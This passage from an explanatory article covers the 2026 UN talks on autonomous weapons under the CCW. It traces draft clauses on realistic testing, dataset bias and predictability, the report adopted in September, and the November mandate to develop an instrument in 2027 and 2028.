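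Later drafts changed the wording several times. On 2 September, the chair told delegates that earlier changes were meant to limit testing to simulations so that battlefields would not become testing grounds. He then proposed leaving out "realistic" because its meaning was unclear. Australia and Mexico wanted the word back. Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", because other tests might be enough.

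According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft had also called for tests in "variable" environments. A speaker for Utrecht University and an Asia-Pacific law institute warned that deleting this word would allow tests in too few environments, and suggested "representative and anticipated" instead.

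Realistic, representative and varied tests would differ. Accurate simulations of a single dry road would be realistic but cover only one set of conditions. A representative test would include rare objects only as often as they occur. If one vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, 3,000 simulated encounters would include about three ambulances. Even if the weapon attacked none of them, the 95% upper limit on its error rate for ambulances would be 63%. A test that deliberately varied the objects could include 300 ambulances, and if the weapon attacked none of those, the limit would be about 1%. States need representative tests to estimate the overall error rate and varied ones to find failures that affect rare objects.

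The proposed wording does not specify how a state should show that its simulation resembles reality. TNO's vehicle detector, trained without real photographs of its targets, did poorly on such photographs, so a test using only simulated images could miss the same kind of problem.

### What counts as bias in a data set?

The third clause calls for states to do as much as possible to prevent and mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". This would cover a training set with too few wheelchair users or too many images from one region. The clause does not call for states to measure false-alarm rates for each group, which would show whether their efforts had worked.

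The bias clause might not apply if a military deliberately labels rescue workers as militants, because the clause uses the word "unintended". The word causes the same problem in Directive 3000.09. Under a better clause, states would check whether their labels match the legal categories.

The United States objected that the clause was unrelated to international humanitarian law. It proposed limiting the clause to bias that may increase the risk that a weapon will "identify, select, and engage civilians or civilian objects". This wording states the purpose more clearly, but it leaves out wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom the law also protects. A detector trained on few images of people with raised hands could endanger surrendering soldiers without increasing the risk to civilians.

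Ukraine wanted to replace "should" with "must", arguing that reducing bias is one of the precautions attackers already have to take. Peru preferred "to the extent feasible" to "as much as possible". Türkiye accepted the clause but said that it should not discourage the development of AI models that can withstand jamming. Stop Killer Robots argued that the response to bias must include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because these weapons could reproduce sexism, racism and ableism.

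### The Red Cross case against unpredictable weapons

The December draft would also prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC considers this essential because it puts the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The reasoning is that attackers can't reliably meet their obligations to distinguish civilians from military targets, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions if they don't know what the weapon will attack.

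The July draft added that a weapon's operation and functioning should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Pakistan explained that people can anticipate a weapon's behaviour only if it is predictable, and that their judgement is useful only if the weapon is reliable, behaving that way consistently. It added that investigators need traceability and explainability to establish who was responsible after an attack. Britain noted that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle and the origin of its data, so the traceability requirement could have encouraged states to keep records of training data.

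Russia said that the meaning of these terms was unclear. Türkiye objected that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and asked to insert "adequately" before "predictable and reliable". The objection is reasonable because no weapon is fully predictable. A gunner does not know exactly where the next shell will land, but can estimate how far shells will scatter and keep them away from a village.

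A frozen classifier may be predictable in this limited sense if testers know its error rates in the conditions where it will operate. A classifier that learns during operations is harder to predict because its error rates can differ from one run to the next, as they did in Lim and colleagues' experiments. The Red Cross argument is therefore strongest against weapons that learn without limits or resets, and applies less clearly to frozen weapons that developers have tested well for a particular place.

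Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini make a related argument in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (2022). The title refers to an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a school bus too slightly for people to notice, and a classifier labelled it an ostrich. People would not make this mistake, and the classifier's developers may be unable to explain or anticipate it. The three scholars therefore want humans to keep control over attacks and be able to stop a weapon when its perception fails.

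Their argument holds even if machines make no more mistakes than people. A commander can forbid attacks in fog if the weapon is known to fail in fog, but cannot plan around errors that follow no recognisable pattern. The school bus is an extreme case because someone deliberately altered the image. The Air Force's missile detector is more relevant to ordinary use, since it was confidently wrong without any reported interference by an enemy. Human control also helps only if a person can recognise the object. Anyone can tell a bus from an ostrich in a photograph, but an untrained person cannot tell MSTAR's vehicles apart in radar images.

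The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasted these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A classifier cannot learn a permanent label for that bus from its appearance, because the bus's status changes. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also avoid the difficulty of labelling someone as a fighter. Under either proposal, a weapon could still mistake a civilian lorry for a tank.

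### Is existing law enough?

An earlier United Nations record of the talks includes the view that humanitarian law "applies and is sufficient" without a new treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel hold this view. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

The case against a separate ban on weapons with unpredictable effects is stronger than it may seem, because existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether the cause is a careless gunner or a bad training set. The United States opposed such a ban because it thought other prohibitions already covered these weapons. It also argued that new wording could misstate established duties, which is a valid concern when some states have not joined the treaties that contain those duties.

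Existing law does not specify how many kinds of civilian vehicle a test should include or when a retrained classifier needs another review. The United States itself objected to an "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" because humanitarian law contains no such norm. That makes it harder to claim that the law already covers everything in the draft. The United States could reply that the law sets duties and lets each state decide how to meet them, as the United States has done in Directive 3000.09. Under that approach, outsiders have little assurance about states whose rules are vague or secret.

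### What the Group adopted

The Group reached consensus on its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The evening before, the chair had proposed stopping the clock so that the session's last day could continue past midnight. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was lost in the adopted version, which no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. These four terms were missing from the December draft but had returned in the July one. Compared with the December draft, the adopted version also drops ethical considerations and narrows its scope from international law in general to humanitarian law.

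Removing the references to design and development matters most for training data. The December draft called for states to take all its prohibitions and measures into account at those stages, when developers choose examples, define labels and decide whether a weapon can learn in operation. Legal reviewers can still examine these choices, but often only after developers have made them.

According to a United Nations transcript, the text still contained a clause on mission parameters on the last evening, when Türkiye put its interpretation on record. Türkiye understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Under this reading, a weapon might be allowed to change its classifier as long as it kept to the authorised target category, area and time. Human Rights Watch does not list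 the clauses on bias and modifications among the provisions lost, which suggests that they survived in some form.

Türkiye also stated that nothing in the report should be "read as requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". The December draft contained no such requirement and only encouraged states to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye's statement does not bind other states, but it shows how strongly a state may resist outside inspection of its data. Under a future agreement, states could instead disclose error rates by type of object, or describe the training data without sharing the images. Either would be harder to verify than the data themselves, but would give other governments something specific to question.

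### Two more years

By September, 76 states had called for negotiations, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the treaty's membership. About 100 states supported binding rules at the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a protocol to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and the consensus rule prevented the majority from adopting it.

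Procedure took up much of the week. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* (2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and wanted to confine statements by the European Union and other observers to a single session at the end of the week. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations also rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop".

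Under the compromise of 21 November, which Peru helped to broker, a group of experts will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to begin negotiating a binding treaty and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

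States now have a mandate to write rules, not only discuss them. They can define mission parameters, decide what makes a change material and restore the requirements for predictability. But each step still needs consensus, so the states that opposed a treaty in November can stop the rules from becoming binding even if they accept the text. Some observers want to move the talks outside the CCW if the blocking continues. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could have stricter rules on learning and testing, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel might not.
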